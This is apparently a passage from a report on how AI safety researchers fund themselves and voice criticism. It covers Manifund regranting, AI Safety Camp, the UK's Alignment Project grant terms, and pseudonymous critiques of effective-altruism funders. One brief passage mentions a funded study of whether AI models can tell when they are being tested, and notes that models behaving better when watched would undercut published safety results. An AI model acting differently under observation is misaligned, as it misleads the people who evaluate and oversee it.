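Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a wish list for 2026, leans further towards the companies. Six of the 34 people on it work at Anthropic and one works at Google DeepMind. One of the six, Joel Becker, was at the independent testing group METR when Manifund announced him in 2025. The list also includes Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million. But Habryka is on it too, as is Michael Trazzi, who organises protests against the race to build AI. Manifund says that being contrarian or controversial shouldn't disqualify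 anyone. Not everyone on the list has agreed to take part.

The rules don't stop an Anthropic employee from funding a critic of Anthropic, but the employee would have to do so under their own name and give written reasons that colleagues could read.

Regrantors' support for Lightcone Infrastructure, Habryka's organisation, is the clearest sign that they knowingly replace money that other funders refused to give. Four of them gave it $135,000 in the 2025 cycle, and two explained that it has trouble getting money from the usual funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about ten times as much for Lightcone in 2025.

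### Three weeks' pay

Half of the 146 regrants in that cycle were for $6,500 or less. Chen estimated in 2023 that $10,000 covers one or two months of one person's salary after tax. The Long-Term Future Fund treated $100,000 a year as a typical stipend, and at that rate $6,500 lasts a little over three weeks.

Several regrantors often fund the same project, so some recipients received much more money. Five projects received at least $100,000 from regrantors, and all five were organisations or teams. The largest grants that look like support for one person's living costs were $38,000 for "general career support" and $32,000 for a three-month career change.

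If the grant is $6,500, the researcher in the earlier example, with a $200,000 budget and a 75% chance of finding a willing regrantor, can expect to replace about $4,900. That makes r only about 0.02, compared with 0.49 for the three independent funders in that example.

A small grant can still help a lot at the right moment. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of the philosopher Robert Long's time so that, instead of applying for jobs, Long could study whether AI systems might be conscious. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Hoogland's previous group, Timaeus, got its first $143,000 from four regrantors, then $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and eventually merged with Resolution. Richardson says in *Reviewing AI safety regranting* that larger funders could see who had backed Timaeus and why.

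Regranting and crowdfunding are good ways to start a career or an organisation that large funders will end up liking. They don't help much if those funders already know the applicant and have said no. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker suspected that a fraction of a $50,000 budget was too little for the kinds of projects his contacts might have recommended.

Other small funds have similar limits. Scott Alexander's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that he could fund only 42 of 654 applicants across many causes, mostly with $5,000 to $100,000 each.

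Crowdfunding provides even less money. In 2023 about 40 people with no connection to the regranting programme gave $95,000 to proposals on Manifund, or about $630 for each of the 150 projects that had asked for money. A few campaigning groups have raised far more through the site's charity. For example, Grantable's *Manifold for Charity Inc*, which draws on tax filings, lists $100,000 for PauseAI US, but it doesn't show whether the money came from many small donors or one large one.

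### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which newcomers to the field join a research project, often led by someone who isn't well known either. Its organisers, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, disagree about whether AI can be made safe. Ellen thinks nobody can make artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) safe, so he accepts only projects that try to stop AI progress. Linsefors, who is responsible for most of the projects, thinks safety is probably possible but isn't sure, and she accepts almost any project with a reasonable plan.

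With the FTX money frozen, the camp stopped paying its three staff in June 2023. One left, and Ellen and Linsefors ran the ninth edition as volunteers. They had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which they could spend only on stipends. In January 2024, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt, 2024) announced that they couldn't afford to volunteer again. A former participant had donated €5,000, and five people had offered $7,000 on Manifund. Manifund would cancel the five offers unless others added $21,000 before the deadline.

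Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks, and AI Safety Camp raised about $60,000. That was a large sum for the site, nearly two-thirds of what those individual donors had given there in 2023. But it was less than a quarter of the frozen FTX money, and would have paid one person for about seven months at the Long-Term Future Fund's rate. By December 2024 the camp was asking for money again, for the next month's stipends and for salaries to run the eleventh edition. The organisers didn't expect that edition to happen unless Manifund donors covered most of its cost.

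It isn't clear which funders turned AI Safety Camp down in the winter of 2023–24, or why. Much of the discussion under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* was guesswork. One reader put the chance that the funders had a good reason at more than 30% and asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp. Another criticised its short list of published papers, its lack of established mentors, and Ellen's habit of promoting arguments that a respected researcher had called crankery. That habit raised doubts about whether Ellen could recognise good research. Ellen admitted that he had shared some posts before they were fit to read.

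The camp's defenders replied that it exists to train beginners, so its papers are a poor measure of its value. The donor of the €5,000 had begun a project there that he was still pursuing at Apollo Research, and thought four of the six people on his team had attended the camp. Another former participant judged the camp less valuable than MATS, the better-known training programme, but roughly 50 times cheaper. An outside evaluation by Arb Research also found enthusiastic alumni, but the organisers had asked for it, and Arb had grown out of conversations at the camp. Ellen agreed that people should treat the evaluation with caution.

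Ellen's opinions put off at least one potential donor. During AI Safety Camp's appeal for its eleventh edition, someone on Manifund told the camp that they were hesitant to fund his campaign to stop or pause AI. Ellen answered that the camp hosted about five such projects a year and roughly five times as many others. So people who give through a crowdfunding site can have the same reservations as a large funder.

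Even so, the quality or type of the camp's work probably explains more of the refusals than dissent does. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given $305,000 to an earlier camp project, "AGI Inherent Non-Safety", which argued for something close to Ellen's own position. A funder that wanted to silence this view would be unlikely to pay for it. Gavin Leech, a partner at Arb and a regrantor, named the camp as one of four programmes for newcomers and said that three of the four had trouble getting money from institutions, which suggests a general reluctance to fund beginners. The explanations overlap, since some people see Ellen's opinions as evidence of bad judgement, and a funder who agrees could turn him down without being hostile to critics.

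A large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, came back in 2025 and recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp. That was more than three times what the public had given the year before, though $110,000 of it depended on matching donations. When the camp later appealed for money for its twelfth edition, up to $50,000 of the match was left, so donors had apparently given about $60,000 again. Regrantors seem to have given none of it, because none of the 146 regrants between April 2025 and June 2026 went to the camp.

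## Do government safety institutes pay for criticism?

On paper, public money looks like the most independent source of replacement funding in AI safety. Governments can pay for research without asking any of these donors or regrantors. A public body usually publishes its rules before anyone applies, and a university can hold the grant, which gives the researcher an employer outside effective altruism. Someone who has fallen out with both Moskovitz and Tallinn could still have a fair chance of getting a grant.

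The Alignment Project is a good test case. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), launched it on 30 July 2025. The project pays for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

### Where the £27 million comes from

The project began with a little over £15 million. That was a lot for this kind of work. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year at about $12 million. (Transformer, a news outlet, disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its own main funder.)

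By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and 60 projects won grants. The winners were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants usually ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000 ($600,000), three times the budget of the researcher in the earlier example.

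Only some of this is taxpayers' money. The public backers are UK AISI, its Canadian and Australian counterparts, and two British research agencies, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. UK AISI also lists four technology companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services) and seven other organisations:

- the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund
- the Canadian research organisation CIFAR
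- Halcyon Futures
- Renaissance Philanthropy
- the Safe AI Fund
- Schmidt Sciences
- Sympatico Ventures

Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is on the list of funders, which supports the case for public money. A critic of Moskovitz may be much better off applying here than to a fund he supports. But OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21% of the total, so companies provided at least a fifth of the money, and a critic of OpenAI has to ask how much say it gets. At the launch, Schmidt Sciences said the project was looking for more supporters "from any sector".

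### Who chooses the projects

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence the selection process and only allows the project to fund more proposals that experts have already vetted. The timing makes this believable, because applications closed in September 2025 and UK AISI planned to decide in November, but OpenAI announced its grant the following February. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects, which may have been the next 12 on the list.

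However, the rules allow more influence than OpenAI says it used. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, each funder may score the full applications by its own criteria. OpenAI apparently chose not to, but its statement covers only one grant in one round, and the permission applies to every funder. An applicant who has criticized Anthropic or Microsoft can't tell from the published rules whether either company will read the application.

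UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and rejected about 87% of applications after a short first form. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the institute's own researchers, called research sponsors, review these forms. The timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the results. The sponsors then spent several weeks helping the shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and a separate panel judged the final versions. Keeping the sponsors off that panel was sensible, because they might have favoured projects they had helped to design, but it didn't help applicants the sponsors had already rejected.

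UK AISI said in advance that rejected applicants wouldn't get individual feedback. This is understandable with 700 rejections, but a critic who is turned down has to guess at the reason, just as they would with a private funder.

The judges seem less tied to the movement's opinions than those at most of the funds described so far. In its announcement to the AI safety community, UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen research areas that the community "currently underrates". The UK government's official call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed people who were only beginning to explore the subject. A funder that looks for people outside the field is less likely to have heard that someone inside it has a reputation for being difficult.

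The separation isn't complete. The project's seven expert advisers guide its direction and research focus. One of them, Buck Shlegeris, runs Redwood Research, which is among Coefficient Giving's largest grantees. Another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, and a third, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. UK AISI has also recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These people are well suited to advise on alignment, and there is no sign that they blocked anybody. But a critic who worries about their influence elsewhere will find some of the same people involved here.

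### Research on AI systems, not on companies

The project's two questions are how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when the systems try to, and how to design systems that don't try. UK AISI sets out both in *Our priority research areas*. For further ideas, the institute suggested looking at lists of open problems from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

An investigation into whether OpenAI has kept its safety promises, or whether a large donor has distorted the field, would be hard to present as an answer to either question. UK AISI said it welcomed non-technical applications, including policy studies, if they fitted its priorities, but it also asked applicants to consider how their work would meet the needs of industry or regulators. A study that helps regulators supervise companies might meet those needs, but a study of the regulators' own mistakes seems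 less likely to.

The awards that UK AISI and the winners have described are all for technical or theoretical work:

| Recipient | What the grant pays for |
|---|---|
| LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | An AI system designed to have little agency of its own and to reason in a way people can inspect |
| Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere | Rules and incentives for keeping advanced AI under control |
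| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford | A training method with more predictable results |
| Benjamin Van Roy at Stanford | A mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system |
| John Duchi, Van Roy and Ramesh Johari at Stanford | What data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences |
| Three research leaders at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen | Whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them |

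UK AISI picked the first three to show the range of its portfolio. The two other Stanford awards appear in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) announced its own award. Six awards aren't enough to tell what the other 54 are for, but these six are what one would expect from the two questions.

Technical research can still embarrass powerful people. If the ELLIS team finds that models behave better when they notice a test, the safety results that AI companies publish will be less reassuring, and so will the results of UK AISI's own tests. Van Roy's model could show that a company's training method is dangerous. Such findings can harm a company more than an angry blog post can. But they are criticism of a method, and the researcher need not accuse anyone of bad faith or attack funders.

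LawZero is the most interesting case because Bengio has publicly criticised the race to build more powerful AI. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest systems. A project that the AI companies help finance still supported his organisation. But he is also one of the world's most cited scientists and one of the project's seven advisers, so we can't infer much from his success about an unknown critic's chances. UK AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but it didn't explain how it handled Bengio's when it announced LawZero's award.

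UK AISI has its own reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. It advertises "priority access to top models" when recruiting staff, and it can't easily test the newest systems if the companies stop cooperating. The government also wants people to use AI. In the February press release, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and presented alignment research as a way to overcome it. A government-funded researcher who concluded that people should trust these companies less would be working against that goal.

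### What a grantee may say

DSIT has published an example of its grant agreement, which applies only to projects that DSIT funds. Other backers may set different terms. UK AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the project and the funder, and that start-ups financed by venture capital might face more limits.

DSIT's terms let grantees own what they produce and use the grant to publish and publicise their results. They can also spend it on giving evidence to parliamentary committees, responding to relevant public consultations, and offering independent advice to the government. They can't spend it on lobbying, political activity or asking for more money. A professor could therefore tell a parliamentary committee that the government's AI policy was a mistake and charge the time to the grant, if it fitted the purpose of the project, but would need another funder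 for a campaign to change that policy.

The clauses about reputation are more worrying. A grantee must immediately report any event that could damage DSIT's reputation. DSIT can treat it as a default if any director or employee of the grantee "brings the Authority into disrepute" during the funding period, whether or not that person works on the project. It can then suspend payments, end the grant, or demand back some or all of the money it has paid. It has to give the grantee a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem, but only if it thinks the problem can be fixed.

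At a university, this clause covers thousands of people. If a lecturer in another department accused UK AISI of protecting the AI companies, DSIT might never consider invoking the clause, but a head of department who had read it would have a reason to ask the lecturer to tone down the criticism. Senior scholars did much the same for Open Philanthropy over *Democratising Risk*, even though Open Philanthropy hadn't put anything in writing.

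DSIT can end a grant without alleging misconduct, because either side can terminate the agreement on 30 working days' notice (about six weeks). A hypothetical project with £450,000 spread evenly over two years would lose roughly £310,000 if DSIT gave notice after six months. DSIT wouldn't pay the cost of laying off staff, and the agreement's dispute procedure doesn't cover decisions to withhold money or terminate the grant.

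Two other clauses affect whether a grantee can have several funders. A grantee who wants another donor to fund part of the same project has to tell DSIT, which can refuse at its sole discretion. A grantee also defaults by taking money from a third party whose activities are likely to bring DSIT into disrepute. UK AISI told applicants that co-funding was allowed if they declared it, so DSIT may rarely object. But a research group that took a DSIT grant to rely less on one donor would give DSIT a say over its other funders.

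These clauses seem to be general precautions for spending public money, probably not written with AI critics in mind. A department owes it to taxpayers to be able to stop paying an organisation caught in a scandal. None of this shows that DSIT has punished a grantee for an opinion, and most private funders can also decline to renew a grant without giving a reason. But under the agreement, a grantee who criticises DSIT depends on the goodwill of its officials, much as Open Philanthropy's grantees depended on its staff.

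In October 2023 Michelle Donelan, then the minister in charge of DSIT, publicly attacked two academics over their social media posts about the war between Israel and Hamas. Both sat on an advisory group for part of UK Research and Innovation, which suspended the group and investigated. The investigation cleared both academics, and DSIT paid one of them £15,000 in damages. No research grant was at stake, but the episode shows that a minister can react to what academics write in their own time, and that a research funder can act on the minister's complaint before anyone has checked it.

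### Who can use the money

Public money suits people who already have an institution's backing. The person leading a project needs an employment contract with the organisation that holds the grant, so most doctoral students can't lead one. UK AISI said independent researchers could apply and it would usually pair them with a host. The host would sign the agreement and carry the risk of whatever the researcher said. CEA carried the same kind of risk for the Long-Term Future Fund, and became cautious.

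DSIT normally reimburses the host monthly for money it has already spent. A university can easily wait for reimbursement, but somebody who has just lost another grant can't. Nearly seven months passed between the launch and the announcement of the winners.

For those who get through, the grants are large enough to live on. The ELLIS award supports five researchers full time for two years, which is more than almost any regrant could do. In the earlier formula, an applicant with average chances and a $200,000 budget had

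r = 60/800 = 0.075

That chance is higher than the about 0.02 for a typical regrant, but lower than the 0.2 assumed for an ordinary independent funder. It applies only to critics with a suitable alignment project, and only in years when the fund is open.

UK AISI's alignment funding has not been dependable in 2026. When the government announced the first round's winners in February, it promised a second round that summer. By mid-August applications were still closed, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, but expected to offer further academic grants instead. UK AISI gave no reason, and nothing suggests that it was displeased with anyone. But a researcher who criticised a donor in February, counting on the summer round as a fallback, would have had to find other funding.

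### Other public programmes

UK AISI has run two smaller schemes, which also fund research on problems the institute chooses. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 systemic safety grants of up to £200,000 each for independent research on protecting infrastructure and social systems such as healthcare and finance. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 and offered £50,000 to £200,000 for work on subjects such as cyber-attacks and AI misuse. The systemic grants come closer to examining how companies and public services use AI, but their purpose is still to make the technology safer to deploy.

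The institute's remit can change too. When the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. After that, someone whose main complaint about AI companies concerned either subject had less reason to apply, however good their work was.

Canada partly joined the British programme for this kind of research, so its institute is a limited alternative for somebody whom the British have turned down. The Canadian institute is one of the Alignment Project's backers, as is CIFAR, which runs research for the institute. Davidson (2025) advertised the call to CIFAR's readers in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*. Pooling the money made larger grants possible, but the two governments share an application form and a shortlist, which makes them less useful to a critic than if they decided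 separately.

A government can quickly stop funding research it has already agreed to support. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation, which finances much of the country's university research, began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities. They included many on diversity and on misinformation, a subject on which academics often criticise technology companies. Researchers could lose a grant without having offended anyone, because the administration had changed since they won it.

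The same month, the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard University after Harvard rejected its demands to change how the university was run. The administration said it was acting against antisemitism. The freeze hit scientists who had nothing to do with the dispute, so a publicly funded researcher can suffer for a position their employer takes.

Harvard sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the freeze was unlawful, partly because the government had retaliated against constitutionally protected speech. The administration said it would appeal. If Good Ventures or Tallinn dropped a grantee for an unwelcome opinion, the grantee would have no such claim, because the American constitution restrains governments, not private donors. This protection is an advantage of public money, but Harvard, which had the largest university endowment in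 the world, waited more than four months for the ruling. A researcher living on one grant would probably have had to take another job by then.

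## Do anonymous channels bring out criticism that people withhold under their own names?

Replacing a funder can take months and often fails. A critic can instead keep their current funder and criticize anonymously. In the earlier formula, anonymity lowers p, the chance that the funder withdraws because of the criticism. How far p falls depends on who can learn the critic's name. The criticism can only achieve something if the right people read it.

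| Channel | Who can learn the name | Who sees the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| The funder's own feedback form | Nobody, unless the message gives it away | The funder |
| A survey by an outside body | The outside body | The funder, usually as totals and unsigned comments |
| A public post under a pseudonym | Nobody, unless the post gives it away | Everyone |
| An intermediary | The intermediary | Whoever the intermediary tells |

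### Forms and surveys

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which has hosted EA Funds since 2025, has long accepted anonymous messages through a form run by its community health team. Forms like this are cheap to run and probably useful for small complaints. But the messages are private, so outsiders can't tell whether a funder deleted a message or changed a grant because of it, and the critic can't easily tell either.

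Large American foundations often pay an outside organisation to survey their grantees. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Grantee Perception Report* is a confidential online survey that compares a foundation's results with those of similar funders. A companion survey goes to applicants the foundation turned down, possibly including some it rejected for criticising it. The Hewlett Foundation has regularly commissioned the grantee survey since 2003. It receives a report that protects respondents' anonymity, and its staff change their practices in response where they think it necessary.

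Many grantees don't answer surveys. When the Packard Foundation surveyed its grantees in 2018, 629 replied and about 455 didn't, a response rate of 58%. The Heising-Simons Foundation's *Sharing Our Foundation’s 2022 CEP Grantee Perception Report Results* (2023) gives a response rate of 57% for a voluntary, anonymous survey.

The missing answers would matter a lot in a survey about fear. Suppose a funder asks 100 grantees whether they have held back public criticism of it to protect their funding. If 57 reply and 20 of them say yes, the true number could be from 20 to 63, because the other 43 may have been afraid to answer or just busy.

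None of the main AI safety funders seems to have published a survey of this kind, although it would answer several of the questions that divide the four views. A funder could commit, before seeing the results, to publishing them. The Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Grantee and Applicant Perception Report (2025)* (2026) is a recent model. It presents summary findings from grantees and applicants alongside the foundation's response.

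### Ten authors without names

The most ambitious pseudonymous criticism of the movement's funders is *Doing EA Better*, which ConcernedEAs published in January 2023. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* is an extract from it. The full post runs to more than 20,000 words, and about ten people contributed to it without pay. Most of them worked on existential risk, and most either depended on precarious grants or were living on savings while they applied for new ones.

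They had reached most of their criticisms separately, then discovered in private conversations that others agreed. They believed that many more people did too. They stayed anonymous because they believed that criticizing the movement publicly would risk their careers, their access to its events, and their chances of getting another grant.

Much of the post is about how people in the movement think. The authors argued that calling a researcher "value-aligned" usually means that the researcher accepts a particular package of philosophical and political views, and rarely means only that they want to do as much good as possible. The authors said they had several times seen grantmakers publicly dismiss scientific work because the people doing it weren't value-aligned enough. They also complained about everyday matters, such as having to make large purchases with their own money on a verbal promise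 of repayment. Somebody waiting for a grant renewal might be less willing to raise that openly than an employee with a contract.

Besides the counter foundation and other proposals described earlier, they wanted the big funders to split into smaller independent ones within three years. They proposed that funders report conflicts of interest in detail and, though they were less sure about this, publish the minutes of grantmakers' meetings. To slow the movement of staff between funders and grantees, they proposed a waiting period of about five years for anyone moving from one to the other.

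### How readers received it

The post got a long and serious discussion, much of it about subjects other than funding. One reader called it a grab-bag of suggestions, some of which contradicted each other. Another thought it was too long to discuss easily, and its authors soon began republishing it in parts. A senior AI safety researcher wrote that he had a low opinion of the average forum post and didn't usually go to the forum for ideas about reforming the movement. He also said that people who made good contributions quickly earned a reputation among those he knew, even without social connections. Ten people sharing a pseudonym can't use a reputation in the same way when they apply for jobs.

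John Halstead, a researcher who had worked at one of the movement's core organisations, disputed the need for pseudonyms. Cremer and Kemp had used their real names, and he asked which other major critics had suffered serious personal consequences. He had co-written a critique arguing that most of the movement's spending was highly suboptimal, and had benefited from it because people found the arguments good. He thought it was circular to publish under a pseudonym and then cite the post as evidence that critics need pseudonyms.

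The authors replied that Halstead was in a poor position to judge, because his name was well known and his views were closer to the movement's mainstream. They argued that fear prevents people from publishing, so there would be few examples. In response, Halstead cited Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was very young when he criticised the movement's views on economic growth and was richly rewarded for it. He also pointed to a well-received critique of the movement's research on when advanced AI will arrive, by authors he hadn't heard of.

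Halstead's examples show that criticising the movement's research under one's own name can be rewarded, but they are weaker evidence that the same is true of accusing its grantmakers of favouritism. The reply to Halstead is also plausible, but it has the weakness noted earlier of treating silence as proof of fear.

One reader thought it contradictory that the post's authors complained about critics having to hide while accusing named individuals of coming close to racist and even fascist ideas. The people named had to defend their reputations against anonymous accusers who were not risking their own.

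A few weeks later, someone on the forum argued in *the number of burner accounts is too damn high* that so many temporary accounts were a sign that "we're failing at something", and regretted the lack of trust. Three years later, Thorstad was more positive in *Getting it right* (2026). He cited the ConcernedEAs debate as an example of self-criticism and judged the movement's internal critics "surprisingly numerous and well-treated" compared with those of other communities. That may be right about critics who use their names. The ConcernedEAs debate shows only that people took the arguments seriously, because a funder that can't identify the authors can't punish or forgive them.

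### What changed afterwards

Readers had suggested ways to turn the long list into decisions. Young (2023) asked people in *Possible changes to EA, a big upvoted list* to post one reform per comment and vote on each, because he thought leaders were more likely to respond to a short list with visible support.

The closest thing to an official answer was a 2023 project on reforms. *Project on organizational reforms in EA* (Wise, Gooen and Donald, 2023) describes about two person-months of work, most of it by Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism. She interviewed around 20 people and catalogued nearly all the forum's posts and comments on reform from the previous year. Sam Donald, who worked at Open Philanthropy, the main funder, compiled a separate long list of ideas for his employer, so at least one person there went through the forum's proposals systematically.

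They found few clear wins, because thoughtful people often disagreed about whether a reform would help or do harm. A wider range of funders seemed more clearly beneficial, but harder to achieve. Their summary doesn't mention *Doing EA Better*, so we can compare its requests with later events but can't credit it with them:

| Request in January 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Detailed reporting of grantmakers' conflicts of interest | The reform project wrote advice on conflict-of-interest policies, which funders could ignore |
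| Legal, financial and social support for whistle-blowers within six months | The project produced a written guide to whistle-blowing and other ways of raising concerns |
| Break up the big funders within three years | EA Funds separated from Open Philanthropy in 2023, but Open Philanthropy stayed whole and grew |
| Publish the minutes of grantmakers' meetings | No large funder appears to have done so |
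| Set up a counter foundation within twelve months | Nobody appears to have done so |

*2023 project on reforms in EA* lists the outputs in the first two rows, which are the most modest versions of what ConcernedEAs wanted. A guide can help a whistle-blower find whom to call, but it won't cover their living expenses. The separation of EA Funds was a much bigger change, but both organisations gave their own reasons for it, and Cremer had proposed breaking up the funders before ConcernedEAs did.

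### Other pseudonyms, and people who pass messages on

The essay mentioned earlier, which warned about cryptocurrency billionaires before FTX collapsed, was also pseudonymous. Its author signed it Sven Rone for fear of harming their career, according to *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*. A related comment gave reasons to be wary of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Readers voted it down heavily, and its author eventually deleted it. The pseudonym let the essay's author publish a warning they wouldn't have signed with their own name. The warning turned out to be important, but it didn't persuade the movement to stop depending on FTX's money.

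A pseudonymous group called Omega criticised laboratories that receive AI safety grants. The forum index *criticism of work in effective altruism* shows 83 comments on Omega's June 2023 critique of Conjecture, a London start-up, but only two on its general introduction to the series, so readers evidently had more to say about a particular organisation.

Omega also questioned whether Redwood Research's output justified its cost. Redwood has since received one of Coefficient Giving's very large grants, though its research has also changed a lot. Coefficient's grantmakers may have read the critique and disagreed, or decided that it no longer applied.

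An intermediary can check a story before passing it on. In 2022, someone preparing a critical review of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which made grants to local groups, opened a form called *Anonymous criticisms of CEA*. Contributors could leave their name and contact details for follow-up questions, and the reviewer promised not to publish these without permission. This is better than a form that allows no follow-up, since the reviewer can ask for evidence and compare complaints. But contributors have to trust the reviewer's discretion and ability to keep the file private.

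Investigating and publishing anonymous complaints can take a lot of time and money. In 2023 Ben Pace of Lightcone Infrastructure published complaints by two former workers at Nonlinear, a small AI safety organisation, with the workers' names changed. He spent hundreds of hours investigating and paid each of them $5,000. Nonlinear strongly disputed the account and later published a long reply. The invented names protected the two from strangers and future employers who searched for them, but their old employer knew who they were.

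### How a pseudonym fails

In a small field, what someone knows can identify them. Suppose a pseudonymous post reveals that a funder overruled its own adviser, and only 40 people knew this beforehand. Without other clues, each of the 40 has a 2.5% chance of being the author.

The post also describes a meeting that only the five people on the project attended, which raises the chance for each of them to 20%. One of the five left angry. If we think that person is ten times as likely to have written the post as any one of the others, the chance becomes

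10 / (10 + 4) = 71%

A funder inclined to retaliate now has someone to suspect. If the guess is right, the pseudonym hasn't protected the writer. But there is a 29% chance that one of the other four wrote the post. The person who left angry may then lose a grant over something they didn't write, and will have trouble denying it because nobody has openly accused them.

The author could leave out the meeting, but then readers would have less reason to believe the story. ConcernedEAs had the same problem. They based some claims on personal experience, and offered doubters as much detail as they could without exposing themselves or others. They also told readers to ask around. Readers who already knew people with similar experiences could do that, but a donor outside the movement would have to take the claims on trust.

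Anonymity weakens an argument less than it weakens testimony. If a pseudonymous critic shows that a funder has made an arithmetic mistake, anyone can check the sum. If the critic says that a grantmaker made a threat in private, readers have to judge the critic's honesty without knowing who they are, even though this is the kind of accusation for which critics most need anonymity.

One proposal on the forum was to hide everyone's name so that pseudonyms wouldn't stand out. A commenter on *The Forum should consider anonymizing names* objected that organisations use the site for annual reports, job advertisements and fundraising, and that the content of these posts would identify most of their authors.

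Anonymous critics also give up the rewards of being right. Thorstad counts at least 115 forum posts that discuss his work, and he has also been invited to conferences. Pseudonymous critics can't accept an invitation or list a post on a CV without revealing who they are. Writing 20,000 words without pay or credit is a considerable sacrifice for somebody living on savings.

### What happens when people have to sign

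The closest parallel from research in other fields is a 1994 study by the management researcher David Antonioni, in which 183 employees rated 38 managers. He randomly assigned the employees to sign their ratings or give them anonymously. Those who signed gave their managers higher ratings. The managers preferred the signed feedback, which suggests that the people receiving criticism may not be the best ones to choose the channel.

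Scientific journals have tested this with peer reviewers. Susan van Rooyen and colleagues (1999) ran a randomised trial at the *BMJ* with 125 papers, telling some reviewers that the authors would learn their names. Of those reviewers, 35% declined to take part, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous. The completed reviews were almost identical in quality, at 3.09 out of 5 for named reviewers and 3.06 for anonymous ones.

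In 2000, Elizabeth Walsh and colleagues published a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* that was less favourable to anonymity. They randomised 408 manuscripts to signed or unsigned review, using only reviewers who had already agreed to sign. The signed reviews were better and more polite, and their writers recommended publication more often. But 24% of the reviewers they asked had refused to sign, so the trial left out the people most worried about using their names.

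These studies suggest that anonymity leads more people to speak and makes them harsher, but does not improve what they say. One pseudonymous forum user similarly reported adding fewer caveats and spending less time checking their opinions than they would have under their real name, but found pseudonymity a helpful way to start posting.

It also matters whether "confidential" means that nobody knows the critic's name or that somebody promises to keep it secret. In an experiment by Anthony Ong and David Weiss (2000), students had a chance to cheat and were later asked about it. About three-quarters of the cheaters admitted it when their answers were anonymous, but only about a quarter did when the researchers promised confidentiality. The gap may be different for grantees, because admitting to cheating isn't the same as criticising a funder. Still, a survey firm that keeps a list of who said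 what shouldn't assume that respondents will speak as freely as they would without one.

Unlike a forum post, a review in the journal trials goes to an editor who asked for it, knows who wrote it, and has to make a decision after reading it. An anonymous critic of a funder usually has no such reader. ConcernedEAs wanted institutions to set up clear mechanisms for feeding criticism into their decisions, which would give critics a reader with a decision to make.

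### When judges and donors hide

Funders use anonymity too. Three of the twelve recommenders in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round were anonymous, as are some of the donors to Lightcone Commons and Manifund. The *BMJ* trial supports keeping judges anonymous, since more of them will agree to serve if applicants can't identify them. Anonymous judges may also decide more honestly, because they can reject a friend's project without losing the friend. An anonymous donor can support an unpopular critic without becoming a target too.

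Aberdein's *Anonymous Arguments* traces similar disputes to nineteenth-century journalism, which was commonly anonymous. Defenders of anonymity argue that the widest range of voices won't be heard without it. This is a good reason to protect people who would otherwise stay silent, but a weaker reason to protect a judge with money to allocate, who already has influence.

Applicants also need to know about judges' conflicts of interest. Someone who has publicly attacked an AI company can't tell whether an anonymous judge works there, so they can't ask the judge to stand aside. If donors are anonymous, applicants also don't know whose money it is.

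Funders could protect judges and still give applicants most of the information they need. They could publish the full list of judges without revealing how each one voted or, if a judge insists on complete anonymity, disclose that judge's employer and main sources of income. In a small field, those details might still identify the judge. But judges who worry about that can decline to serve, while most applicants have to seek funding.

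### Whistle-blowers inside AI companies

Services for whistle-blowers at AI companies address a different danger, that an employer will fire or sue someone who reveals what it is doing. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (formerly OAISIS), which the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported in 2025, runs a service called Third Opinion. Employees who are unsure whether something at work is dangerous can anonymously ask independent experts about it, without handing over confidential documents, and then decide whether to take the concern further.

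Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to give certain staff who work on safety risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers internally, and to keep them informed of the company's response. The law also forbids retaliation against these staff.

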